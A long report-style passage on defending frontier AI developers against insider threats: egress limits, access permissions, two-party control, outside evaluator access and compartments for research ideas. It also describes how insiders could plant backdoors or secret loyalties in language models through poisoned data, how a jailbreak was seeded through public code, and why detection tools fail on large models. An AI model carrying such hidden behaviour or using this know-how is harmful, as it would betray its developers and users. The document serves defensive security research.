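Connections between buildings need more protection. The draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Traffic from a Weight Enclave must also travel through hardened conduits or cables with alarms. The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, and for now it forbids direct network connections between enclaves.

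### Separate management networks

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends putting the management controllers, firmware tools and other administrative systems in the most protected class of network, with tightly controlled access. A researcher could then submit jobs but could not reach those systems. This separation would also hinder an intruder with a researcher's password, or a careless employee who ran the wrong command.

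Restricting access to the network gives little protection against administrators, who need that access to do their work. A developer can limit this risk by dividing their powers and requiring two people to approve the most dangerous actions. It can also send logs of their activity to storage that nobody can alter, as RAND advises, although the logs are only useful if someone outside the administrators' team reads them.

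Requiring administrators to log in through the protected network slows repairs. Suppose 10,000 accelerators stop once a day and an administrator needs an extra 15 minutes to log in. Over a 90-day run, the developer would lose 225,000 accelerator-hours, or about 1 per cent of the total. People under pressure to restart an expensive run will be tempted to keep a quicker, unofficial way in that bypasses the network's protections.

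Separating these networks is one of the easier improvements because it doesn't require new accelerators. The first version of the SL5 draft concentrates on cutting the whole network off from the outside, isolating the enclaves and making accelerators resist a hostile host. If accelerators could reliably resist such a host, a corrupt administrator could still shut down a run but would find it much harder to steal the weights.

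### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network, so larger models take longer to steal. Developers often store each of a model's parameters, which are learned numbers, in two bytes. At that size, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing the number of bits by the connection speed gives the minimum time needed to copy the model. The table also shows two smaller targets, the same model and an imitation with 20 billion parameters, both compressed to half a byte per parameter.

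| Outbound limit | Full model (2 TB) | Compressed model (500 GB) | Small imitation (10 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 80 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 2.2 hours |
| 100 kbit/s | About 5 years | About 15 months | 9 days |

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy the full model overnight. Limiting outgoing data to 100 kilobits per second would slow the theft so much that a rival seeking commercial advantage would probably find the model obsolete by the time it was copied. The limit applies to every insider who uses the network, including administrators and state recruits, whatever their permissions. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft.

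Compression weakens this result, because a thief may accept a slightly worse model that takes a quarter of the time to copy. A small model trained to imitate the full one would be much worse, but someone able to train it inside the protected network could remove it in days. Ten gateways with a limit of 100 kilobits each would together let the full model out in six months, so the limit has to cover the enclave as a whole.

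Legitimate traffic is a bigger problem. If each token takes four bytes, a limit of 100 kilobits per second lets through about 3,000 tokens a second, enough to serve roughly 60 people at 50 tokens a second each. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, which is enough to copy the whole model in under three hours. If monitoring forced a thief to hide the weights in 1 per cent of that traffic, copying the model would still take only 12 days.

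Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if a model is much larger than the output it has to send. Their main example is a developer that uses its best model internally to automate research. They suggest reducing the output further, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or sending out only a general plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside the enclave would carry out. A company that sells access to its best model can't reduce its output as easily. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart left open whether a developer could keep serving users at all under SL5 protection.

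The limit would also hinder training across several sites. Two data centres that train one model have to exchange very large sets of corrections, and under the draft anything above the limit must travel on encrypted drives. One speculative solution in the draft is to synchronise the sites once a day by physical delivery.

An insider can carry 2 terabytes out of a building on one pocket-sized drive, and limits on network transfers don't prevent this. The developer also needs searches, two people present in sensitive rooms and a record of every drive. RAND also recommends tracking decommissioned hardware until it is destroyed. Stealing a copy kept outside the enclave is even simpler. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

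Egress limits don't protect algorithmic insights either. A 50-kilobyte file of code would take four seconds to leave at 100 kilobits per second.

Anthropic is the clearest public example of a developer that uses bandwidth limits. In May 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards for the release of Claude Opus 4, it said it had placed preliminary bandwidth controls on the environments that hold its model weights. It gave no figure, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Guo and Tomlinson mention limits on gateways as an option for high-security data centres but name no company that uses them. The SL5 drafters haven't chosen a number either. The equipment is simpler than a new accelerator, and organising a business to work within a low limit is probably the harder part.

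### How an insider could corrupt a model

Much of the risk of sabotage remains even with controls against theft. *AI Integrity* distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

A subverted model might show a political bias in everything it writes, which evaluators should be able to find by asking enough questions. A model with a backdoor might write insecure code, but only when a trigger appears in its input. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue the attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger and try to hide this. According to the paper, models lacked the abilities needed for a secret loyalty when it was written but might gain them soon.

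An insider could try to plant such behaviour through the data, the code or the weights. Outsiders can already put harmful material on public websites, but they can't be sure that a developer will collect it or that it will get through the developer's filters. An employee can study those filters and can access the private data that developers use to refine a model after its first stage of training. *AI Integrity* suspects that developers check this private data less carefully than material from the internet, which would be a mistake if the threat comes from inside.

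Changes to code can have the same effect as changes to data, because code determines which examples a model is trained on and which answers it is rewarded for. An insider could also train a corrupted version elsewhere and swap it for a genuine checkpoint. Crude damage to the weights is easier to notice, since the model's error rate jumps and engineers can compare the model with earlier checkpoints.

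Experts disagree about how hard sabotage is to detect. *AI Integrity* describes it as fairly easy, because tests would reveal a weaker model. Thiergart warned of covert sabotage that gradually wastes a developer's resources and is very hard to detect. Both can be right, because a developer will notice if a model suddenly fails its tests, but if a run performs 2 per cent worse than it could have, the developer has no clean run to compare it with.

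Thiergart expects states to have much stronger reasons for sabotage once AI systems do most AI research, because a delay of weeks might then decide who leads. *AI Integrity* instead considers state sabotage unlikely until AI matters more to weapons and critical infrastructure. Neither argument covers an employee with a grudge, such as the intern in the ByteDance case, who allegedly disrupted the training process. *AI Integrity* calls such attacks plausible but leaves them out of its scope.

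The paper names states as the most likely attackers and rates insiders as moderately likely, although the two overlap when a state recruits an employee. It singles out senior executives, who may be able to override security rules and pass off unusual access as business. These ratings are based on judgement rather than a count of attacks.

### The evidence for poisoning attacks

The technical evidence is better for backdoors than for secret loyalties. *AI Integrity* cites Souly and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, who planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters using only 250 malicious documents. Larger models did not need more documents. But the backdoor they tested mainly made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than making them favour a foreign government while appearing honest. The paper also cites Bowen and colleagues, who tested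 24 models and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of bad data faster than smaller ones did.

*AI Integrity* uses the figure of 250 documents to estimate how good a filter would need to be. At 1,150 tokens each, they contain about 287,000 tokens. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text lets through one poisoned token in a thousand, so an attacker would have to supply 287 million. That is only 0.00029 per cent of the 100 trillion training tokens assumed for a model with 5 trillion parameters. The calculation extrapolates a long way from results on much smaller models. It also assumes that the filter never removes good text. If it rejected 1 per cent of good text, the developer would lose a trillion useful tokens.

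Some attacks may defeat filters altogether. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, Draganov and colleagues told an AI system exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would cause, but the system still couldn't identify the poisoned examples. Other researchers found that a model can learn a backdoor even when neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in its training data.

In the main example from outside the laboratory, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. In 2025 he showed that the text helped users get past the model's safety rules. This suggests that one person with no inside access can influence a commercial model, though the effect fell far short of a hidden loyalty. *AI Integrity* gives no confirmed case of an insider planting a backdoor in a frontier model.

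A developer can't rely on finding a backdoor after training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme that IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, started to detect hidden behaviour in finished models. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights. This was quick and worked best on small models that they could compare with others, but the signs became too faint in large ones. Other teams worked backwards from a model's behaviour to find the trigger, which was more successful but took much more computing power.

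Neither approach solved the problem for large language models, which accept too many possible inputs for anyone to search. Reese and colleagues also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, so investigators may struggle to tell an attack from a flaw. Even after finding a backdoor, the teams could not be sure of removing it completely. These limits make it more important to control and record how a developer builds a model.

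### Signed code, provenance and repeatable training

A digital signature on code shows who approved it and that nobody has changed it since. If a cluster runs only signed code, an insider can't secretly edit a data filter just before a training run. But a harmful change that passes review will also get a valid signature, so the reviewer needs to be independent of the person who wrote the change and have enough time to understand it. This slows down research, where people may change their code many times a day.

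Developers can sign checkpoints in a similar way. The system calculates a hash when it saves a checkpoint, signs the hash, and checks the file against it before anyone loads the checkpoint. This would reveal if someone swapped one checkpoint for another, and it lets a developer confirm that the model it serves to customers is the one it approved. But the weights change with every training step, so there is no fixed hash to check them against during the run, and a signature can't reveal that the training itself went wrong.

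Provenance records partly fill this gap by showing where a model came from. For data, *AI Integrity* recommends recording the source, the date and every later change, and keeping the files in storage that nobody can overwrite. If another AI model wrote the text, the record should name that model, because a model can sometimes pass on its traits to a second model built from the same base, even through harmless-looking text. A corrupted model might therefore corrupt its successor. The paper also suggests planting known harmful examples to test whether the filters still catch them.

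A complete record of training would contain the weights, data and settings at every step. For a 2-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 200,000 terabytes. A smaller record would keep the order of the data, the code version, the random seeds and signed checkpoints saved at regular intervals.

Reviewers could repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and see whether they get the same result. Suppose a run has 1,000 such segments and reviewers repeat ten at random, which would take 1 per cent more computing. They would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching an unrecorded change confined to one segment. If an insider had interfered with 100 segments, the chance of catching at least one would rise to about 65 per cent.

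Repeating a segment of training on many accelerators doesn't normally give identical weights, because the chips round their numbers and small differences in the order of calculations can change the result. Reviewers would have to allow some variation, and a careful insider might hide tampering within it. Repeating a segment also confirms only that the recorded code and data produced the checkpoint. If the recorded data was already poisoned, the repeated run will reproduce the backdoor.

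Someone therefore has to examine the data as well. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until automated checks clear it, and sending suspicious material to a human reviewer. They also want developers to record which version of the checking software screened each item, so that developers can screen it again when the software improves. They concede that the best available checks can't stop a sophisticated attacker. These rules cover data coming in from outside, so preventing an employee from altering it after screening depends on access controls and a second person's approval.

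*AI Integrity* recommends dividing knowledge of the filters between teams, so that no single insider understands all of them. It acknowledges that engineers who can't see the whole system may build worse filters, and that the few who can see it become more powerful. The paper describes all its proposed defences as underdeveloped, including the monitoring of models after release for harmful behaviour that earlier checks missed. A developer that adopted them would make corruption harder to hide and easier to trace, but could not yet prove that a finished model had not been corrupted.

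## Controlling who can copy, change or use a model

Access to a model can mean reading its weights, changing them, running the model through an interface, or running it without safeguards. A developer can grant each of these permissions separately. If it grants them all together, most of its staff will have more access than their work requires, and so will be able to do more harm.

| Permission | What it allows | Who needs it |
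|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Seeing the numbers themselves, and copying them unless something prevents it | Some researchers who study the inside of a model, engineers tracing faults, and the few people who set up new copies |
| Changing the weights | Training the model further, or replacing a checkpoint | Teams that train and refine the model |
| Running the model through an interface | Sending prompts and receiving answers | Most staff, and customers after release |
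| Running the model without safeguards | Getting answers that the released model would refuse to give | Staff who test for dangerous abilities, and some safety researchers |

Some of these permissions include others. Anyone who takes a copy of the weights off-site can run it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A member of a training team may be able to remove the model's refusals with a little further training, without taking a copy. But a tester who runs the model without safeguards can't see the weights. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights, so a developer could withhold that access from most staff without stopping their work.

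Research nevertheless creates pressure for broad access. Popular software for debugging models and studying their internals loads the full weights, and researchers often can't predict which checkpoint they will need next. Giving a whole team permission is also quicker than working out what each member needs, and people notice delays much sooner than unnecessary permissions.

### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

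Restricting access to a few authorised people does not protect the weights if an unguarded copy sits on a test server. RAND therefore treats centralising the copies as a precondition for many other controls. At SL2, a developer keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. Researchers may still copy a model to another server for their own work. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

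At SL3, authorised people also have to work with the weights through software that makes copying them hard. RAND describes three designs that give researchers different amounts of freedom.

The narrowest design offers only functions that the security team has checked. In ordinary use, people send text and receive text. For further training, a researcher can send inputs in numerical form, receive the results of the model's final layer and send back corrections without seeing the weights. Checking these functions is difficult because the team has to consider what repeated calls could reveal. If a function returns a single weight, a thief can copy the whole model by calling it many times.

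A freer design lets researchers run any code they like on the weights but limits how much data comes out. RAND suggests a total limit, such as less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, and a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a 1-terabyte model. But if all 50 accounts used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would come out each year, or 60 per cent of the model, so the developer would need to enforce the total limit as well as the personal quotas.

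Researchers who need the most flexibility can work in an isolated room, where they can run any code and see unlimited output. The computers there have no outside connection, and nobody may bring in or remove an electronic device. This would suit people who study a model's internals, but it is expensive and hard to provide for many researchers at once.

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to use the output-limited design, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. These limits do not apply to people who only send prompts to the model. The experts' disagreement over how far to cut access was partly about interfaces, because authorising a researcher is less risky if she can't copy what she works on.

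### How much a shorter list helps

Suppose each authorised person has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised through a bribe, a threat or a stolen account. The chance of at least one compromise is then 63 per cent among 1,000 people (1 − 0.999^1000) and 4.9 per cent among 50.

The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the chance of at least one compromise if the true figure is ten times lower or higher.

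| Authorised people | 0.01% each | 0.1% each | 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% |

Cutting the number of people with access to a model from 1,000 to 50 reduces the risk almost twentyfold if compromise is very rare. But if one person in a hundred is compromised, even 50 people are too many to trust with a model they can copy freely, and the design of the interface matters more than the number of people with access.

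The calculation also assumes that people are compromised at random, but recruiters choose their targets. An intelligence service that can approach 50 people will pick the 50 most promising from a list of 1,000. If the developer cuts the list to 50, the service can still approach all of them. The cut therefore helps less than the table suggests, but the service can no longer choose among 1,000 people, and the developer can vet and protect 50 more thoroughly.

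Having many possible targets helps a recruiter, who can pretend to be anyone and so can fit the story to the person. RAND gives the example of an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast. The recruiter can invent a scheme that would supposedly slow it down, without mentioning a foreign government. A recruiter with 1,000 names has a good chance of finding somebody who will believe such a story.

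### Permissions that expire

Under SL3, nobody has permanent access to the weights, and people must renew their permissions periodically. Researchers who change teams therefore don't keep access to their old checkpoints indefinitely. Fewer people also have access on any given day. If 200 researchers each need the weights for two weeks a year, spread evenly, only about eight will have access at once. An intruder who steals one of their passwords at random then has about a 4 per cent chance of picking someone with access.

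Time limits are much weaker against an employee, who can wait until she is given access or invent a reason to request it. Two weeks is also plenty of time to copy a model if the interface allows it. The main benefit of time limits is that she has to make a new request when her access expires, which gives someone a chance to ask what the work is for and leaves a record if her answer is false. The developer loses this benefit if its system renews permissions automatically, or if a manager approves 40 renewals at once without reading them.

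### Two-party control

Two-party control means that a sensitive action requires a second person's approval. SL3 requires it for making full copies of the weights and for changing sensitive code, including the code that controls access to the weights. Engineers must not be able to bypass this approval. RAND warns about "force submit" features that skip it and about staff who can edit the protected files directly.

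The protection gained by requiring a second person's approval depends heavily on how the approver is chosen. Suppose 200 people are authorised, and two of them are compromised but don't know about each other. If one asks to copy the weights and the system picks an approver at random from the other 199, it will pick the second compromised person about 0.5 per cent of the time, and that person has no particular reason to help. But if the two are colluding and the requester can choose the approver, the control gives no protection.

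Choosing approvers at random has weaknesses too. If the requester can withdraw and resubmit a request, 100 attempts give a 40 per cent chance of drawing the accomplice at least once. The system should therefore keep the same approver when someone resubmits a request. A randomly chosen colleague may also not understand what she is approving, but limiting the draw to qualified reviewers makes the accomplice more likely to be chosen. If only ten other people know the code well enough to review it, and one is the accomplice, the chance of drawing that person rises to 10 per cent.

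Honest approvers are a bigger problem than accomplices if they approve out of habit. Someone who has received 30 legitimate requests a day for months will probably stop reading them carefully. If honest approvers accept one request in five without checking it (an invented figure), a malicious request to a random approver has about a 20 per cent chance of success, 40 times the chance of drawing the accomplice. Adding more authorised approvers therefore does little good if none of them reads the requests.

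The best remedy is probably to ask for fewer approvals. If the interface prevents copying, researchers can run routine experiments without approval, and approvers can concentrate on the rare requests that would create a new copy or change the access rules. A developer can also test its approvers by sending them harmful requests. RAND recommends giving outside testers employee credentials to see what an insider could do, and these testers could also ask a busy colleague to approve something suspicious.

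At SL4, RAND also calls for a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the interface code takes effect. This gives several people time to see the change and block it, and stops an attacker who controls two employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. The rule covers only the software that guards the weights, which should change much less often than the code for ordinary experiments, where a day's delay would be intolerable.

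### Administrators and executives

Administrators who can edit the access rules can get around all these controls, for example by adding themselves to the list of authorised people or reducing the number of required approvals from two to one. Changes to the rules therefore need at least as much protection as the weights. Someone outside the administrators' team should approve each change, and the people who maintain the approval system should not be able to exempt themselves from it.

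Companies often keep a spare key or a powerful account in case the normal system fails, and whoever controls it can bypass the access rules. At SL5, RAND recommends barring both alternative access methods and key recovery. A developer that followed this advice would have no spare key or emergency account for an insider to misuse, but losing a key could lock it out of its own model.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes hardening every interface to the weights, including those for insiders, so that no one can take or change the weights alone. It also suggests that key people who could undermine security on their own may need special protection. This protection matters only where the hardening has not fully removed that power. A developer should first try to remove it, because protecting people from threats doesn't stop them from choosing to misuse their positions.

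An executive may be able to get a model copied without changing any settings, by asking a subordinate to approve a copy for an important customer or a confidential project. The subordinate may reasonably fear losing their job if they refuse. If they approve it for that reason, the copy has two people's approval even though the executive alone made the decision. Requiring a senior executive's approval, as SL3 does for full copies, stops junior staff from acting alone but doesn't stop an executive from pressuring a subordinate in this way.

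RAND lists two attacks that work through a company's leadership. An investor or partner can gain influence over the company and use that influence to get access, perhaps by promoting a joint project that requires staff to use the partner's software. Executives can also knowingly agree to give an outsider access, often in secret. In both cases, the request would reach the policy engine with proper approval.

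Defending against executives depends on people who can refuse them. Under SL4, the security team can veto business decisions that weaken security, and the developer vets its investors. Staff also have instructions for contacting people outside the company about suspicious access, for example the FBI if a senior official is involved. These measures help only if the security chief can use the veto without being dismissed, which depends on the board. They also don't establish who should decide if the board wants to hand over the model.

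### Misusing a model without stealing it

An employee can do serious harm with an unreleased model without copying it. Someone with permission to run it might ask for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, then take home a few pages of answers. Limits on copying the weights don't prevent this, and the answers are too small for an egress limit to stop.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains why unreleased models are especially useful for this. Developers usually run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, to measure what a model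 can do. Anthropic used one in a trial of whether Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols.

A few people need helpful-only versions, which lack the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, because those refusals can make it hard to measure how much the model knows. Most staff, such as engineers who use a new model to write software, can work with the safeguards on. The developer can give them separate access to a helpful-only version if their work requires it.

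Delaney and colleagues want developers to report these risks to regulators under the headings of means, motive and opportunity, which are borrowed from criminal investigation. Means are the insider's skills plus whatever the model adds to them. Developers would assess means by comparing the internal model with public ones, for example in controlled experiments on weapons-related tasks, and by checking whether the internal model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff. Evidence about motive includes background checks, security violations and the number of employees flagged as a concern.

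Opportunity depends mostly on permissions. Delaney and colleagues ask for approximate counts of the employees and contractors who can query the model, fine-tune it, access its weights or use versions with reduced safety filters. These categories nearly match the four permissions, and a regulator could see at once from the counts if 1,000 people could use a version that only 20 needed. Developers would also report whether they log every interaction with the model and search the logs for unusual patterns. Logging is especially important for this kind of misuse because the prompts may be the only evidence. It is less useful against an employee whose job is to ask dangerous questions, because her harmful prompts look like the ones she writes for work.

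Delaney and colleagues ask developers to argue that internal use adds little to the risk from models and tools that are already public, not that it carries no risk. This standard is practical because an insider gains nothing from an internal model that is no better than a public one. But if another company releases a dangerous model, the added risk from everyone else's internal models falls, and a developer could justify weaker controls without having made anything safer.

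The reports would have only partial legal force. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard. The passage they quote from both laws mentions models that escape oversight and doesn't mention employees. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does require protection against insider threats, but it applies only to companies that sign it.

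Under the proposal, developers would send most of the insider evidence to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of monitoring and access rules could help an insider avoid them. This secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claims, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the reports will be useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess them.

### Access for outside evaluators

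Some people who need deep access to a model don't work for its developer. Independent groups such as Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, check developers' claims about safety. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. The Code doesn't define "sufficient". Developers worry about leaks and tend to grant little access, and evaluators complain that they can't do their work properly.

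*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) aims to clarify this dispute by matching kinds of access to the risks they create. The British defence think tank RUSI published the paper, which draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project and would be among the companies granting access, although it doesn't necessarily share the views in the paper.

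The paper adopts three levels of access from earlier research:

- At the lowest level, evaluators send prompts and see the answers, with only basic documentation.
- At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and can fine-tune it on their own data.
- At the highest level, they have the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

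Evaluators with deeper access can run better tests. An evaluator who can only send prompts can try a limited number of them, and may misjudge why the model answered as it did. But the access levels also grant permissions as a set, whether or not the test requires them all. Someone at the middle level can change the model, and someone at the highest level can both read and change the weights.

A more detailed list in the paper separates querying a model, reading its internals, changing them and adjusting its settings. This is a better basis for deciding what access each evaluator gets. Someone testing whether the safeguards hold needs only the normal interface. Someone testing whether the model could help build a weapon may need a version without safeguards, but not the weights. Evaluators looking for signs of deception inside the model may need to read its internals, but usually have no reason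 to change them.

Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks of outside access: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, manipulation, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials and persistent access. They propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls follow principles that would also suit staff, such as granting the least privilege, sharing only necessary data and setting an end date for access. Assigning responsibility matters more with evaluators than with staff, because the developer can't supervise another organisation's laptops and hiring as it can its own. Hurel and colleagues also call for common terms and shared standards, which would save evaluators from negotiating access from scratch with every developer.

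The highest level of access conflicts with RAND's advice that a developer at SL4 should never let third parties access the weights or the protected systems that hold them. An evaluator could instead write the test, have the developer's staff run it on those systems, and receive only limited output. That would protect the model, but the developer would see the test in advance and could prepare the model to pass it. The evaluator would also need proof that staff had run the test on the right model, which signed checkpoints and attestation could partly provide.

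If an evaluator must inspect the weights directly, providing access in an isolated room at the developer's site is safer than sending a copy, though it would still be an exception to the SL4 rule. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked after the company sent copies to approved researchers.

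## Protecting research ideas that people carry in their heads

Inspecting a model in an isolated room keeps an evaluator from taking the weights, but she and every researcher on the developer's staff can still leave work with ideas in their heads. Zero trust can check a researcher's request to open a design document, but not what she later tells a friend about it.

### Why algorithmic insights escape access control

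In an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a thief can steal a training recipe by copying the code, photographing a document or drawing the recipe out of its author in conversation. The thief needs only one of these to work.

Some insights are much harder to steal than others. A custom training pipeline may have tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise, while a new way of prompting a model may fit in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that modern language models are built on, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

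A stolen insight may be of little use to a thief who can't apply it or sell it to someone who can. Some insights lose their value within weeks because competing developers discover the same thing. Outsiders can work out other insights from a released product.

Three cases help test the possible controls. An engineer leaves for a rival after four years of work on many parts of training. Someone hides a recorder in a meeting room. A researcher remembers one decisive trick that she could explain in a minute, such as an order for presenting the training data that cuts the required computing by a third.

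### RAND's five levels for insights

RAND's July 2026 framework extends its earlier work on securing model weights to protecting research insights. The team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten others contributed separately. The team also interviewed eight experts at more length and reviewed published research and espionage cases. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well different defences would stop them. The team compared the two sets of judgements to calculate "gap scores", which showed where a draft security level was too weak or too strong for the attackers it was meant to resist.

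The framework lists 44 attack vectors. Their nine categories cover unauthorised code, stolen credentials, flaws in access controls, ways around those controls, attacks specific to AI, human intelligence, access to data or networks, physical access, and supply chains. The team took 38 vectors from the weights report and added six:

- knowledge that former employees take with them
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone through apparently innocent conversation
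- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place

Most of the additions would be nearly useless for stealing terabytes of weights, but they suit a secret that fits in a sentence.

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate them with Dr Chen, who selects training data at an imaginary company and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. The table shows the main additions at each level and what she would receive.

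| Level | Main additions for insights | What Dr Chen receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of laptops and networks, test models kept off the public internet | The full recipe, which any employee can open |
| ISL2 | Sharing by need to know, access by role, encrypted devices, exit procedures | A summary, if the training team's leader agrees |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, sensitivity labels, a ban on personal devices for research, an insider-threat programme | A summary without the techniques, sent through a logged channel |
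| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-party control, soundproof rooms, searches at exits | A summary with a hidden mark that identifies her copy |
| ISL5 | Staff confined to one compartment, no remote work, government-standard secure buildings, possibly housing on site | A summary that two people deliver by hand, from authors she can't identify |

Each level includes those below it. A developer also needs suitable protection for its weights, because they can reveal some of the techniques that produced them, but it could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. RAND thinks many developers may already have most of ISL1 and ISL2 in place, and compares ISL3 to normal practice at security-conscious defence contractors. The two highest levels would change how a company works and might require government help.

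RAND presents the levels as a rough guide and warns against using them as a compliance checklist. The list of attacks is incomplete, and the framework covers theft but mostly leaves out tampering. It doesn't rank the measures within a level. It also doesn't estimate the damage from losing a particular insight, so a developer can use it to learn what ISL4 would involve but not whether ISL4 is worth the effort.

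The evidence behind the framework has weaknesses too. Only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research, compared with four in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human-intelligence attacks. The people who would have to work inside the compartments therefore had little say in judging them. The appendix that the report cites for the full scores is about compartments and contains no scores. One chapter describes yes-or-no ratings that the team converted to a five-point scale, while another describes ratings from 1 to 5. The experts' broad agreement that people are the main weakness is believable, but readers cannot check how strongly they held that view about any particular attack.

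### What compartments protect

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle of insight security, because without them a single spy can take every insight. If 300 researchers share five valuable insights, and each researcher has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of working for a foreign service, the chance that at least one does is 26 per cent.

If the developer divides the staff into five compartments of 60, with one insight in each, the chance of losing at least one insight is still 26 per cent, but the chance of losing all five falls below one in a million. Compartments therefore do much more to limit the size of a loss than to prevent one. People who can see across compartments weaken this protection. If ten managers know all five insights, the chance of losing all five rises to about 1 per cent.

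When an engineer changes teams, the developer can close his access to the old compartment, but he still remembers what he learned there. If he leaves after four years and four teams, he may know as much as an engineer at a company with no compartments. ISL5 deals with this by making transfers rare and sometimes requiring a waiting period. That would be a heavy restriction at a company where people expect to change projects often.

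Compartments help against a hidden recorder only if people keep their conversations within them. A recorder in a room used by only one team captures that team's secrets, but one in an executive meeting may capture secrets from several compartments in an hour. Compartments can't stop a researcher from revealing a decisive technique that she needs for her work, but they do reduce the number of colleagues who could reveal it too.

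RAND also suggests "canary traps" at ISL4. The developer gives different people slightly different versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with one altered setting, and watches for those versions outside the organisation. Unlike a hidden mark on a document, an altered number survives when someone memorises and repeats it. But a rival that uses a stolen recipe will rarely publish it, so the developer may never see the altered version. Researchers might also build real experiments on a false setting, so the method seems safer for release dates than for scientific details.

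### The cost to research

The main objection to compartments is that research depends on people learning things that nobody knew they needed. The summary Dr Chen receives covers only what she asked about. If reading the full recipe would have led her to a better question, she won't think to ask it, and each further exchange needs another approval.

Compartments can also hide mistakes. Suppose the recipe looks efficient only because some test questions have slipped into the training data. Dr Chen knows the data and might notice the problem, but the summary leaves out the details she would need. With compartments, fewer colleagues can challenge a team's claims about its results, including claims about safety. A developer could give a small group of reviewers access to every compartment. Those reviewers would have the same dangerous breadth of knowledge as the ten managers, but the risk is probably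 worth taking for results that affect whether a model is safe to release.

Supporters of compartments reply that with open sharing, an attacker needs to recruit only one person. In RAND's example of a company without compartments, an employee pastes the complete recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and an attacker can get it through any one of their accounts.

RAND's experts generally agreed that security was needed and that strict security would be a burden. They disagreed about whether a particular company's insights were valuable enough to justify that burden. Most participants from the intelligence community thought measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted it. Neither group could point to a measurement of how much compartments slow AI research.

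The best-known example of protecting research ideas comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Borpujari (2021) puts its workforce at more than 600,000 over its lifetime, most of whom did not know its purpose. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, allowed workers to know only what their jobs required and barred travel between sites without his permission. According to the Nuclear Museum, scientists rebelled against these rules. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted that weekly talks among its leading scientists were essential for solving hard problems. The museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* presents the talks as his answer to the conflict between secrecy and collaboration.

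The compromise was to let scientists talk freely inside Los Alamos while keeping the project's other sites strictly separated. The project built the bomb this way, but that doesn't show how long the work would have taken with more openness or less. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Separating the other sites could not stop him, because he worked at the site where the most important ideas were brought together.

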